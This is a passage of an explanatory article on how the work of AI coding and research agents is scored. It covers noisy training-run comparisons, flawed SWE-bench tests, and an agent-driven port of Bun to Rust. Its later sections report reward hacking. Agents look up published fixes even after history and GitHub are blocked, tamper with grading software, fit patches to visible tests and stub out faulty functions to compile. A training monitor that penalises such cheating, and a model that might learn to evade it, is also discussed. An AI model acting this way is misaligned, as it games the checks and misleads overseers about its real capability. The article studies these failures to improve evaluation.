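where m is the number from the middle column above. With s = 0 this is the earlier result, 0.45 per cent for 50 edits. If the true effects centre on zero and also have a standard deviation of 0.2 per cent, the winner appears to gain 0.64 per cent, and half of that is real. The agent has found something useful but reports twice its value.

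### The cost of repeated measurement

The standard remedy is to run both versions several times and compare the averages. To detect a true difference d when single runs have standard deviation σ, each version needs about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ/d)²

runs. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 per cent in a two-sided test. The 0.84 gives a *power* of 80 per cent, which is the chance of detecting the difference if it exists. When d equals σ, the formula gives 15.7, so 16 runs per version. (Estimating σ from the same runs raises this to 17.) At five minutes each, the 32 runs take 2 hours 40 minutes. A difference half as large needs four times as many runs and takes more than ten hours. Repeating a kernel timing, by contrast, costs a fraction of a second.

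Giving all 50 edits and the original recipe 16 runs each would take 68 hours. It is faster to run every edit once, which takes four hours, and then give only the best five and the original 16 new runs each, with fresh random seeds, which takes another eight. The final average must leave out the first-round scores, because the scores of the selected edits were probably lucky. Averaging a chance gain of 0.45 per cent with one new result of zero would still show a gain of more than 0.2 per cent.

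Like any evaluation cascade, this one wrongly rejects some good edits. An edit that truly improves the loss by one standard deviation has about a 40 per cent chance of ranking in the top five against 49 useless ones. If the search must not miss such edits, it needs more finalists or more runs in the first round.

*Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) describes a similar procedure for an agent working on aerospace control problems. It first runs an unchanged baseline on several seeds to measure the noise. It then repeats the agent's best result on new seeds, and credits the improvement only if it exceeds the noise by a set margin and the solution is feasible on every seed. Gao and colleagues use a lighter version, which requires a second seed only when a gain is within the measured noise. The second seed halves the accidental gain on average, but doesn't remove it if the first score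 still counts.

### How large the noise is in practice

The 0.2 per cent above is an assumption, and the true figure depends heavily on the hardware. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (2026) measured the noise for a version of autoresearch on a Mac mini, using 26 five-minute runs. The standard deviation for an unchanged recipe was 0.038 bits per byte. Halving the depth setting, which also made the network narrower, lowered the loss by 0.353, more than nine times the standard deviation, so a single run would have been enough to detect it. Detecting an improvement of 0.0047, the total that Gao and colleagues' agents gained from the tuned recipe, would have taken about a thousand runs per version. Their H100s do far more training in five minutes, and the noise there is probably much lower, but the Mac study did not test longer training.

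The hardware used for scoring can also add noise. *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?* (2026) reports that evaluating the same trained model on a different type of GPU changed its loss by up to 0.0045 bits per byte. This is almost as large as the 0.0047 gain in the other study, although the two studies used different models and text. An agent that ran its baseline on one type of GPU and its edits on another could mistake the hardware change for progress. The study avoids this problem by comparing models within the same evaluation session, where the hardware shifts their losses together.

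An agent that controls the random seed could exploit the noise by trying seeds until one scores well and submitting that seed as an edit. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) measured this effect on ordinary classification datasets using AUC, a score that runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect ranking. Reporting the best of 10 seeds raised AUC by 0.016 on average, and the best of 100 raised it by 0.026. The effect almost disappeared on datasets with 5,000 or more examples. For training recipes, the evaluator can prevent seed-picking by choosing the seeds itself.

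### Whether the short run picks the right recipe

Repeating a five-minute run a thousand times would show precisely which recipe is best after five minutes. But people usually want a model that trains for much longer, and a different recipe may then be better. In the Mac experiment, the original model, with 50 million parameters, completed only 20 training steps in five minutes. Halving the depth, the batch size or both allowed between 38 and 133. A smaller model therefore had a large advantage, which would probably shrink or reverse over several hours because the bigger model would also have time to learn.

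The best evidence on whether rankings carry over from small models to large ones comes from a study of training data. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained models on 25 collections of text, at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. For every pair of collections, they checked whether the one that gave the better small model also gave the better large one. With small models of 150 million parameters, which take about 2 per cent of the compute of the large ones, this was true for about 80 per cent of pairs, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

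The team tried eight ways of fitting a curve to the results at several sizes and extrapolating, and none did better for the same compute. The choice of score made more difference. Multiple-choice tests are normally scored by how often the model gives the right answer the highest probability, which for a very small model is little better than chance. When the team used the probability of the right answer as the score instead, they could predict more than 80 per cent of the winners on several benchmarks with 0.01 per cent of the compute. On others, such as BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, even models close to the full size gave poor predictions.

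For autoresearch, 80 per cent is probably optimistic. Magnusson and colleagues adjusted the learning rate and batch size to suit each model size, so competing recipes differed only in their data. An autoresearch agent edits those settings, and the best values for a small model may not suit a large one. The 80 per cent is also an average over all pairs, including easy ones. Late in a search, the remaining recipes are nearly equal, and the large models' scores varied by up to 2 percentage points between seeds, so even a full-sized test may not show which recipe is better.

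Karpathy tested whether the gains carried over to a larger model by applying the agent's changes, developed on a 12-layer model, to one with 24 layers. According to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), the time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, fell from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. This is good evidence, because the final test used a larger model, a longer run and a measure that the agent had not optimised. However, the saving is for all 20 changes together, so some may have contributed nothing. Both models also belong to Karpathy's own nanochat project, and doubling the depth is a small step towards the size of commercial models.

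### Agents that improve other agents

Coding agents can also work on another agent's *harness*, which is the set of prompts, tools and control code around its language model. The scores are even noisier here, because the model's output for the same question may vary between runs and the test sets are often small.

*VeRO* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026), a project at the company Scale AI, measured how well coding agents improve another agent. The coding agent could read records of the target agent's failures, change its code and request up to eight evaluations. It could not see the test questions or replace the target's language model, GPT-4.1 mini. The post that introduced the project covered 105 optimisation runs on five benchmarks, and the later conference paper added 15 runs with an existing prompt optimiser. The table shows the configuration with the highest average, over three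 runs per benchmark.

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | Questions that take several steps and tools | 7% | 26% |
| TAU-Bench Retail | Customer service with a shop's software | 38% | 55% |
| SimpleQA | Hard factual questions | 61% | 73% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 60% | 64% |
| MATH | Mathematics problems | 87% | 86% |

The first three depend on tools, which a coding agent can add or repair. Their scores rose by 8 to 9 percentage points on average across all configurations, while scores on GPQA and MATH hardly changed, even when the team allowed 32 evaluations instead of 8. Ursekar and colleagues conclude that the language model itself is the limit on those two. The GAIA figure may be somewhat inflated, because the team used the same 87 questions to choose the best version and to report its score, but luck is unlikely to explain a 19-point gain.

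Some improvements carried over to other language models. The best shop agent raised GPT-4.1's score from 55 to 79 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 59 to 81. A GAIA agent from the same set-up raised GPT-4.1's score by 7 points but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 6. A change that helped on one task could hurt on another. In one run the coding agent added an elaborate verification tool, which raised the score on GAIA by 6 points but lowered it on SimpleQA by 18, apparently because simple questions did not need the extra steps.

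Other gains disappeared on new questions from the same benchmark. In one MATH run the validation score rose from 78 to 92 per cent, but the test score did not rise with it. The validation set had 60 questions, so the gain was about eight more correct answers. Hu and Tang studied this effect in language models that rewrite their own instructions. When a loop used 16 questions to choose between versions of the instructions, its final score was 13 to 20 points higher than its accuracy on 600 held-out questions. With 256 questions the gap was 1 to 5 points. When the starting instructions were already good, scores in the 16-question loops rose by 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks, but held-out accuracy fell by 2.2 points on one and did not change on the other.

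Hu and Tang also tried stricter rules for accepting a change, including statistical tests, but none produced better final instructions than keeping whichever version scored higher. Checking the first and last versions on 64 unused questions corrected the reported gain on average and used a tenth of the loop's evaluation budget. Any single estimate was still off by about 6 points, so confirming a small improvement takes a few hundred questions.

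Long coding tasks make this expensive. Ursekar and colleagues also tried to improve an agent for Terminal-Bench 2, a set of 89 command-line tasks. One pass through the set cost about $180, so they did three optimisation runs and didn't repeat them. After the best run, the agent passed 33 tasks instead of 27, with 12 new passes and 6 new failures. If each of those 18 changes were a coin toss, a split at least this uneven would occur 24 per cent of the time. The coding agent had also worked on the same 89 tasks, so the result is weak evidence of an improvement.

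The infrastructure affects these scores too. The original agent crashed or ran out of time on 41 of the 89 tasks, and 16 of those were its own timeouts. A time limit makes the score depend on the speed of the computer and of the language model's servers, so a fair comparison has to keep both the same. Two of the runs found and fixed a bug that had caused 11 of the crashes, but only 3 of those tasks passed after one fix and 1 after the other. The rest failed in some other way. A real repair can therefore raise the pass rate less than a lucky prompt does.

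### Research questions without a score

Both loops need somebody to choose a number to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested what happens without one. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers, one on controlling a language model's personas and one on detecting when a model for tabular data meets unfamiliar data. The agent had six days, $3,000 for its language model and access to GPUs to write its own paper on each question. The original researchers then graded the agent's papers as they would conference submissions.

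The agent managed all the engineering, reviewed the literature, repaired broken GPU environments and ran hundreds of experiments. The researchers still rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agent proposed sensible hypotheses, close to the researchers' own first ideas, but abandoned them after weak tests on small or hand-picked datasets. In the personas project, it planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. It left more than half of its language-model budget unspent in both projects.

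An autoresearch agent can tell from a low validation loss that an edit worked, but it has no comparable signal that a hypothesis deserves another week of work. The agent had automated reviewers, and its own reviewer never accepted a draft. It responded by adding caveats and narrowing its claims instead of reconsidering the experiments. The reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human experts, but they also raised so many minor ones that the agent gave them all similar weight.

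Two papers are a small sample, and the graders had their own preferred answers and knew that an AI had written the papers. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software failed in similar ways, so the failures are unlikely to be due to a single model or program. Kirgis and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody knows how much of AI development consists of open questions and how much consists of improving known metrics. Agents have already beaten human experts at the second kind of work, in tasks such as speeding up the training of small models.

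This experiment can't establish whether an automated reviewer could turn research into a scored task, because both papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejects everything would have been right each time. Someone would first have to show that the reviewer can also recognise good papers, and that it still can after an agent has made thousands of attempts to get papers accepted.

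## Bug fixes judged by unit tests

A bug that somebody has already fixed often has a ready-made check, because programmers who repair a bug usually add a *unit test*, a short piece of code that runs part of the program and compares the result with the expected one. Researchers have turned thousands of these repairs into scored tasks for coding agents.

### From a merged fix to a scored task

SWE-bench, released in 2023, set the usual format with tasks from 12 Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Users report a bug by opening an *issue*, and a developer proposes a repair as a *pull request*, a set of changes that the project's maintainers can merge into the main code. *The Verification Horizon* describes how the Qwen Team turns merged pull requests into tasks in bulk.

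1. The pipeline takes a pull request that resolved an issue and separates the fix from the tests that came with it.
2. It restores the project to its state before the fix, inside a container, which is an isolated environment with all the software the project needs.
3. It adds the new tests and runs them. The check must fail.
4. It adds the human fix and runs the tests again. The check must now pass.

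The agent receives the issue and the old code, and it answers with a *patch*, a set of edits to that code. In SWE-bench the agent never sees the tests, and the patch must pass all of them, including regression tests, which already passed before the fix.

One task comes from Django, a framework for building websites, which accepted usernames ending in a line break. A test for this bug can submit such a name and check for an error. It fails on the old code and passes on the repaired code. A patch that rejected every username would also pass this test, but it would fail a regression test that checks that an ordinary name is accepted.

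Steps 3 and 4 show that the tests can distinguish the incorrect old code from the correct human fix. The pipeline doesn't check how the tests score the thousands of other programs an agent may write.

### Correct patches that fail

The tests came from people who already knew the fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives an example from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The issue was a request for type hints to appear in the diagrams pylint draws. The human fix added a helper function called `get_annotation`, which the tests import by name but the issue doesn't mention. An agent that solves the problem without a function of that name fails with an import error before any test runs.

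OpenAI had tried to remove such tasks in 2024. Three engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 SWE-bench problems, and the 500 that were kept became SWE-bench Verified, for a time the standard measure of coding agents. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the 138 Verified problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of the 138. In 35.5 per cent the tests required specific implementation details, as in the pylint case, in 18.8 per cent they checked behaviour that the description did not mention, and 5.1 per cent had other flaws.

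OpenAI chose these 138 problems because a model often failed them, so the share of flawed problems across all 500 is probably lower than 59.4 per cent. But even if the rest are flawless, the 82 flawed problems make up 16 per cent of the benchmark, more than the 5 to 10 per cent that Epoch AI, a research institute, had earlier estimated. The audit was also poorly suited to finding tests that accept wrong patches, since models would tend to pass those problems.

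A test that requires an unstated detail favours a model that has memorised the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, and the model's reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from Django's release notes. Every frontier model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix, or details of the problem statement, for at least some tasks. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro.

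### Wrong patches that pass

SWE-Bench Pro has 731 public tasks from 11 projects, in Python, Go and JavaScript or TypeScript. Each comes with requirements written by a person and the names of any new functions, which ought to prevent the pylint problem. OpenAI audited this benchmark too, in July 2026. According to *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 tasks. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of them broken (27.4 per cent of the benchmark), and a separate panel of engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken (34.1 per cent). OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of the benchmark's tasks were broken and stopped recommending it. The 445 tasks that passed the filter were not reviewed this closely, so the true figure could be higher. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports an independent audit of the whole set and estimates that 15 to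 24 per cent of the tasks are unsolvable.

The engineers and the agents differed most over tests that check too little, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4 per cent of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1 per cent. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a task from a project called flipt that asks for a new cache, a store that saves a program from fetching the same data twice. The tests cover only what happens when something goes wrong, so a patch passes even if its function for reading from the cache always returns "false" and its function for writing does nothing.

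Dan and colleagues, at Scale AI and Reflection AI, went through all 731 tasks and repaired or removed 480 of them.

| Defect | Repaired | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the instructions never state | 119 | 22 |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Grading software or container decides the result | 228 | 19 |
| Tests leave part of the change unchecked | 1 | 33 |
| Instructions give away the solution or the tests | 18 | 4 |
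| Other | 15 | 6 |

This is two-thirds of the benchmark, more than twice OpenAI's estimate, but the two figures count different things. Of the 228 repairs to grading, 223 changed only files such as the script that runs the tests. In the Go projects, for instance, the script ran the whole project's tests before the repair, which could exhaust the memory or the time limit. A task that needed such a repair can still have graded most patches correctly.

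Tasks with too few tests were the hardest to save, because the engineers added missing requirements to instructions but did not write new tests. They removed nearly all of these tasks. To check for false rejects, they had a second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the human fix, write a program from the edited instructions alone. They kept the edit only if that program passed the hidden tests. This check was unlikely to reveal false accepts, because someone trying to write a correct program is unlikely to discover that a useless one would also pass. The team could have looked for false accepts with mutation analysis, as Du and colleagues did for GPU kernels.

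The review took 23 engineers 404 hours, about two hours for each of the 200 tasks that the last round of audits had flagged. Claude Opus 5 then passed 99.4 per cent of the 642 remaining tasks. Unless the model has memorised the original fixes, few of those tasks can still have tests that reject correct fixes.

### Tests that fail at random

A *flaky* test sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code, because it depends on something like timing or a network connection. Dan and colleagues removed 16 of the 731 tasks (2.2 per cent) because the list of required tests named a whole file. If any unrelated test in the file had failed at random, a correct patch would have been rejected. The 2.2 per cent is the share of tasks exposed to this risk, and the random failures themselves may be rarer or more common.

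Even rare failures add up when a patch has to pass every test. If a project has 200 tests and each fails at random once in 1,000 runs, a correct patch passes them all with probability 0.999²⁰⁰, or 82 per cent. The evaluator can run each failed test again and reject the patch only if it fails twice. If the failures are independent, the correct patch then passes 99.98 per cent of the time. However, rerunning failed tests also makes the evaluator more likely to accept a patch that has an intermittent bug of its own.

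### Many attempts at a hard bug

Wrong patches that pass the tests do more damage when the agent rarely succeeds. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 is right, and the tests accept every right patch and 1 per cent of wrong ones. In 100,000 attempts, the tests would accept 100 right patches and 999 of the 99,900 wrong ones. Only about 9 per cent of the accepted patches would be right.

In general, if a share p of attempts is right and the tests pass a share f of the wrong ones, the proportion of accepted patches that are right is

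p / (p + (1 − p) × f).

| Attempts that are right | Accepted patches that are right, if tests pass 1% of wrong ones | If tests pass 10% of wrong ones |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 91% |
| 10% | 92% | 53% |
| 1% | 50% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 9% | 1% |

The same tests can therefore be reliable on easy bugs and nearly worthless on hard ones. Making more attempts doesn't help. In the bottom row, where the tests pass 1 per cent of wrong patches, an agent that stops at its first passing patch will stop after 91 attempts on average, while a right patch takes 1,000 on average. An agent that makes 100 attempts on each of many such bugs will produce a passing patch for 67 per cent of them and a right patch for 10 per cent.

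Adding a second set of tests that also passes 1 per cent of wrong patches would raise the share of passing patches that are correct from 9 to 91 per cent, if the two sets' errors were independent. Often they aren't, because a developer who overlooked a case in one set may overlook it in the other, and an agent that misread the issue will write tests that confirm its misreading.

The formula also assumes f is the same for every bug. An average of 1 per cent could come from 99 tasks whose tests have no gaps and one task like flipt's cache, where doing nothing is enough to pass. An engineer who knew which task had the weak tests could discard its results and trust the rest.

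### What maintainers reject

A patch can fix the bug and still not be good enough to merge. *Research Update* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, compares test results with human review on 18 issues from two large open-source projects. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the human developers' tests 38 per cent of the time. METR's researchers then reviewed 15 of its patches, including 4 that had passed, and judged none ready to merge.

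None of the four passing patches included adequate tests. Three had poor documentation, three had formatting or typing errors, two had other code quality problems, and one didn't implement the main function correctly. The researchers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing patch mergeable, about a third of the time the original developers had spent on the whole task. The sample was only four patches, and the reviewers did not maintain these projects.

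METR's larger study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), dealt with both weaknesses. Four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 patches that five models had written for 95 SWE-bench Verified issues, without being told which patches came from an AI. They also reviewed 47 of the human patches that the projects had merged years earlier, and accepted only 68 per cent.

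Maintainers evidently disagree with one another, or with their projects' past decisions, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68 per cent. A model whose patches maintainers merged 34 per cent of the time would score 50 per cent. Even after this adjustment, about half of the patches that passed the tests would not be merged. The adjusted acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the test score, compared with 35 points before adjustment.

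The maintainers rejected patches for three main reasons: the patch didn't resolve the issue, it broke other code, or its quality was too low, for example because it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Claude Opus 4 produced only a few more mergeable patches than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but more of its failures were due to quality alone. GPT-5's code quality was considerably worse than that of the Claude models.

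These differences can change which model looks best. METR estimated each model's *time horizon*, which is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes successfully half the time.

| Model | Judged by the tests | Judged by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
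| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

GPT-5 ranks second by the tests but ties for last by the maintainers' decisions, level with a model released a year before it. The two measures therefore order these models differently, although both put Claude Sonnet 4.5 first. The horizons are rough, because SWE-bench tasks cover a narrow range of lengths and METR had to extrapolate, so the large gap between the columns is firmer evidence than the order within them.

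METR also had maintainers look at 31 patches that had failed the tests, on 27 issues. They found valid patches on only one issue. This result and OpenAI's finding of flaws in 59.4 per cent of its sample can both be right, because they measure different things. OpenAI counted tests that could reject a correct patch, in problems it had picked because a model kept failing. METR counted correct patches that models had actually written and the tests had rejected, in a small sample that it did not draw at random.

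The study probably understates what agents can do with feedback. Each model had one attempt and, unlike a human contributor, no chance to respond to a reviewer, and the newest model dates from 2025. However, METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which favoured the models. An evaluator could also catch some of the problems that unit tests miss by running the project's own formatting and type checks. Documentation and readability are harder to score, and a maintainer reviewing a patch can only guess whether it will make later changes more difficult.

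### Looking up the published fix

Since SWE-bench tasks come from bugs that people have fixed in public, an agent can sometimes find the answer instead of working it out. Adams, Patankar and Martin (2026), in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, describe a case at their company, Poolside. Over one weekend, a training run for its model Laguna M.1 jumped 20 per cent on SWE-Bench Pro, to about 64 per cent. That would have put it at the top of the leaderboard, above much larger models. The team became suspicious because its scores on other benchmarks had not risen in the same way.

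The containers still held the project's later history, including the fix, and the agent had learned to search it. After Poolside removed the history, the agent looked for the fix on GitHub. When the team blocked GitHub, the agent searched elsewhere on the web. An instruction that defined such copying as cheating made it less frequent but did not stop it. The company now also uses language models to look for known kinds of cheating, and has people and agents read samples of runs to find new ones.

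Other agents also retrieve the fix. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports that an audit at Cursor, which makes a programming tool, found that Claude Opus 4.8 had done so in 63 per cent of its successful runs on SWE-Bench Pro. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark for this reason.

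A model that copies a fix may still be able to write one itself. Dan and colleagues found that a frontier model had copied the reference solution from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it still solved 237 of them. Copying had inflated its score by 114 tasks, which is a lot, but about a third of the number it had copied.

In the repaired benchmark, the agent can connect only to the language model it runs on. The evaluator also applies the finished patch to a fresh container before running the tests, because some agents had altered software in their own container that the tests relied on. The network restriction is stricter than anything Poolside describes, and it suits tasks that need nothing from outside. Adams and colleagues argue that it can't be used for every task, because some require a download and because looking up similar solved problems is an ordinary part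 of engineering that a benchmark ought to allow.

### Training on test results

When the tests provide the reward for training, the model can learn to exploit their faults on every task it meets. Masud and colleagues describe one system that instead scores a patch by its similarity to the human fix, which avoids running the project. This score would penalise a correct patch that took a different approach, and they recommend test results as the main reward wherever tests exist.

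The Qwen Team began by removing bad tasks. They gave an agent the issue, the project, the tests and sometimes the human fix, and had it judge whether the instructions were clear and whether the tests matched them. The bad tasks included issues that were only a few words long or referred to private conversations, and tests that expected the output to repeat a spelling mistake from the original code. The team checked the agent's judgements against tasks that people had labelled, using the F1 score, which combines the share of its positive labels that are right with the share of actual positives it finds. When the agent could see examples and the human fix, it scored 91 per cent for clarity and 81 per cent for the match between instructions and tests.

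Training on the filtered tasks raised the model's scores on SWE-Bench Pro and a multilingual version of SWE-bench, but its score on SWE-bench Verified stayed about the same. Tasks the model never solved were also much more likely to be faulty than tasks it usually solved. Engineers who keep only the hardest tasks for training may therefore be collecting broken ones.

Filtering the tasks doesn't stop an agent from looking up the fix. The team had already removed later history from the containers and cut off the network for tasks that didn't need it. They then compared how often runs with different behaviours passed the tests.

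| Behaviour | Share of runs | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| All runs | 100% | 59.99% |
| Retrieving the solution | 4.32% | 72.34% |
| Looking up a fix elsewhere | 7.03% | 61.69% |
| Fitting the patch to visible tests | 30.00% | 51.62% |
| Tampering with the grading software | 8.25% | 41.47% |

Runs with tampering had a low pass rate, perhaps because agents tamper when they are stuck, while runs in which the agent retrieved the solution had a high pass rate. If the retrieval runs had passed at the average rate, the overall pass rate would have been only half a percentage point lower. But reinforcement learning strengthens any behaviour that earns more reward than average, so a rare shortcut can become common during training.

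To counter this, the Qwen Team added a monitor to the training of another version of the same model. The monitor checks the record of each run, including commands, network requests and edits, and lowers the reward if the run matches a known pattern of cheating. An agent regularly reviews new runs for patterns the monitor doesn't yet cover. The team counted a pass as *hacked* if the run triggered the monitor and as *clean* otherwise. They tested the model on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro and the multilingual version. The last row below is the sum of the two above it.

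| Average over three benchmarks | Trained without the monitor | Trained with it |
|---|---|---|
| Clean passes | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Hacked passes | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| All passes | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The model trained without the monitor passed the tests almost 8 percentage points more often, so anyone who looked only at the test results would have picked it. During its training, the pass rate could stay high while the share of clean passes fell sharply.

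The rise in clean passes is harder to interpret, because some of the hacked passes would have succeeded without the shortcut. If the proportion were the same as in Dan and colleagues' case, 237 out of 351, the model trained without the monitor could have solved about 59.5 per cent of the tasks without hacking, close to the 60.53 per cent for the model trained with it. This is only an illustration, since the two cases involve different models and mostly different tasks. Still, the monitor may have changed how the model gets its answers far more than how many bugs it can fix.

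The monitor also determines which passes count as clean, and the model had trained against it. A model that learned to cheat in ways the monitor doesn't recognise would get the same excellent figures as one that didn't cheat. The team's regular reviews make this less likely, but they feed the same monitor. A more independent test would run both models with the network closed and have engineers who didn't help design the monitor read a sample of the clean passes.

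## Whole programs built or ported against an existing test suite

A *port* rewrites a program in another programming language and, unlike a bug fix, should not change the program's behaviour. When the documentation doesn't cover an empty file or a misspelt option, the agent can run the old program on that input and see what it does. Porting a program of half a million lines can therefore be easier to score than adding one small feature to it.

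### Running the old and new programs on the same inputs

*Differential testing* runs two programs on the same inputs and reports any that produce different outputs. Suppose an agent ports a Python function that halves a whole number, translating `n // 2` to `n / 2` in Rust.

| Input | Python | Rust |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 7 | 3 | 3 |
| −7 | −4 | −3 |

An agent can test a Python program's Rust port by running both versions on the same inputs and comparing the outputs. The original supplies the right answers, so a program can generate millions of inputs without anyone working out the answers beforehand. But the comparison can miss a fault if the inputs are too narrow. For an integer n, Python's `n // 2` rounds down and Rust's `n / 2` drops the fraction, so the results differ only when n is negative and odd. A port that replaced one with the other would pass every test if the generator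 produced only positive numbers.

The evaluator has to ignore differences that don't matter, such as timestamps in a log file. It will also reject a port that corrects a mistake in the original, as an equivalence checker for circuits would. Comparing output also won't show if one program uses ten times as much memory as the other.

An ordinary test suite stores a limited number of inputs and their expected results. It covers much less than a generator can, but people chose those inputs because they mattered. Engineers can sometimes prove that two circuits agree on every input, but they usually have to rely on samples for a whole program.

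### Porting Bun from Zig to Rust

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how coding agents ported Bun, which runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser, from 535,496 lines of Zig to Rust. Zig programmers release memory by hand, and Bun had crashed or leaked memory when its code released memory too early, twice or never. Rust's compiler rejects many of these mistakes or inserts the clean-up code itself. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, isn't a neutral source, because he works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and used a pre-release version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 for the port.

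The team could score the port because it had written Bun's tests in TypeScript, which Bun itself runs, so the same tests worked on both versions. The Linux suite had 60,624 tests containing 1.39 million checks.

1. Sumner and Claude wrote a guide that matched patterns in the Zig code to patterns in Rust. Other agents worked out how long each piece of stored data had to stay in memory.
2. Agents translated the 1,448 files one by one and kept the original structure. For each file, one agent wrote the Rust code, two others looked for faults and a fourth made corrections.
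3. The compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which 64 agents fixed in parallel.
4. Agents repaired crashes and then failing tests until the whole suite passed on six combinations of operating system and processor.

Sumner organised the port as about 50 automated workflows and supervised them himself. It took 11 days and cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year.

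The intermediate checks were easier to exploit than the final one. When Sumner asked for code that compiled, Claude replaced faulty functions with stubs, placeholders that do nothing. He changed the instructions and told the reviewing agents to reject workarounds that needed a long comment to justify them. Before merging the port, he also confirmed that the tests were running, and none had been skipped or deleted.

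The reviewers found faults that the compiler had accepted. In one case, the new code freed memory that another library was still using. Such a fault may crash a program only occasionally, so a test can easily miss it.

One test also failed because of an improvement. It gave Bun a configuration file with 25,000 levels of nesting and expected an error, because the old parser would run out of space. The Rust parser needed less space and read the file without an error.

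### What Bun's tests missed

By early July, eight weeks after the merge, the team knew of 19 faults that the port had introduced, or one for every 28,000 lines of the original. It has fixed them all. Most came from code that looks alike in the two languages but behaves differently, as in the halving example.

| Fault in the port | What users saw |
|---|---|
| A necessary function call sat inside a check that Rust removes from release builds | Live reloading broke in some React projects |
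| Rust code stopped the program on a leftover byte that the Zig code had ignored | Bun crashed on some UTF-16 text with an odd number of bytes |
| An agent left a placeholder value of 64 in place of 2,048 | Bun ran out of room for long filenames in large projects |
| Bun processed colour codes after inserting text into a message instead of before | The package name "oxfmt" appeared as "oxfmtr" |

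Differential testing on random text files would probably have caught the second fault, because the new version crashed where the old one returned a string. It would probably have missed the third, which appeared only after Bun had stored 270,272 long filenames, compared with a limit of 8.4 million in the old version.

Other problems didn't necessarily change any output. *Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) reports that within days of the merge, a user found a function that could leave references to memory Bun had already released. Rust is supposed to prevent this unless the programmer marks the code as unsafe, but this function wasn't marked. The fault appeared only under certain patterns of use, so a program could contain it and still pass all its tests. Sumner's team now runs Miri, a tool that detects such errors, on a growing part of the code.

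In the week of the merge, the team also patched 36 security issues that an attacker could reach, according to *Bun's Rust rewrite hardens runtime, HTTP, and installs* (2026). Some of these may have existed in the Zig version, in which case a faithful port would have reproduced them. Sumner later added continuous *fuzzing*, which feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs to find crashes and other faults. After 100 billion runs of Bun's parsers, it had led to about 15 proposed fixes. A fuzzer can look for crashes without an oracle, but it needs one to detect wrong output.

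The main reason for the port was stability, but the test suite measured only whether Bun still behaved as before. Evidence of greater stability came afterwards. When Sumner's team bundled the same project 2,000 times in one process, the last Zig version used 6,745 MB of memory and the Rust version used 609 MB, although some of that gain came from work done after the merge. Prisma, which runs customers' programs on Bun, tested a failure that had reliably frozen its database connections. The connections recovered on the Rust version, though Prisma claims only that this particular failure is gone.

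The port was in wide use before its stable release. Sumner reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, switched to it in June and started up about 10 per cent faster on Linux. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) confirmed the switch by finding the names of 563 Rust source files inside the Claude Code program. The stable version followed in August. Sumner's release notes for the next version, two weeks later, list 202 fixed issues (jarred (2026), in *Bun v1.4.1*). These aren't necessarily all porting faults, because Bun releases routinely fix older problems too.

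Bun has a second possible oracle, because its developers intend it to replace Node.js, the older program for running JavaScript outside a browser. A perfect port of Bun would keep every difference between Bun and Node.js. In *Bun 1.4*, jarred, ciro and colleagues (2026) report that 1,517 more of Node's own tests now run on every change to Bun. Those tests can detect faults that the port shares with the old version of Bun.

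A port falls behind when the program used as its oracle is still under development. Willison quotes Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of the file-transfer program curl, as saying that curl's developers had fixed about 200 more bugs in a little over three weeks, and that none of several Rust rewrites had those fixes. Users of such a port have to keep testing it against new versions of the original or take over its maintenance.

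### A C compiler that accepts invalid programs

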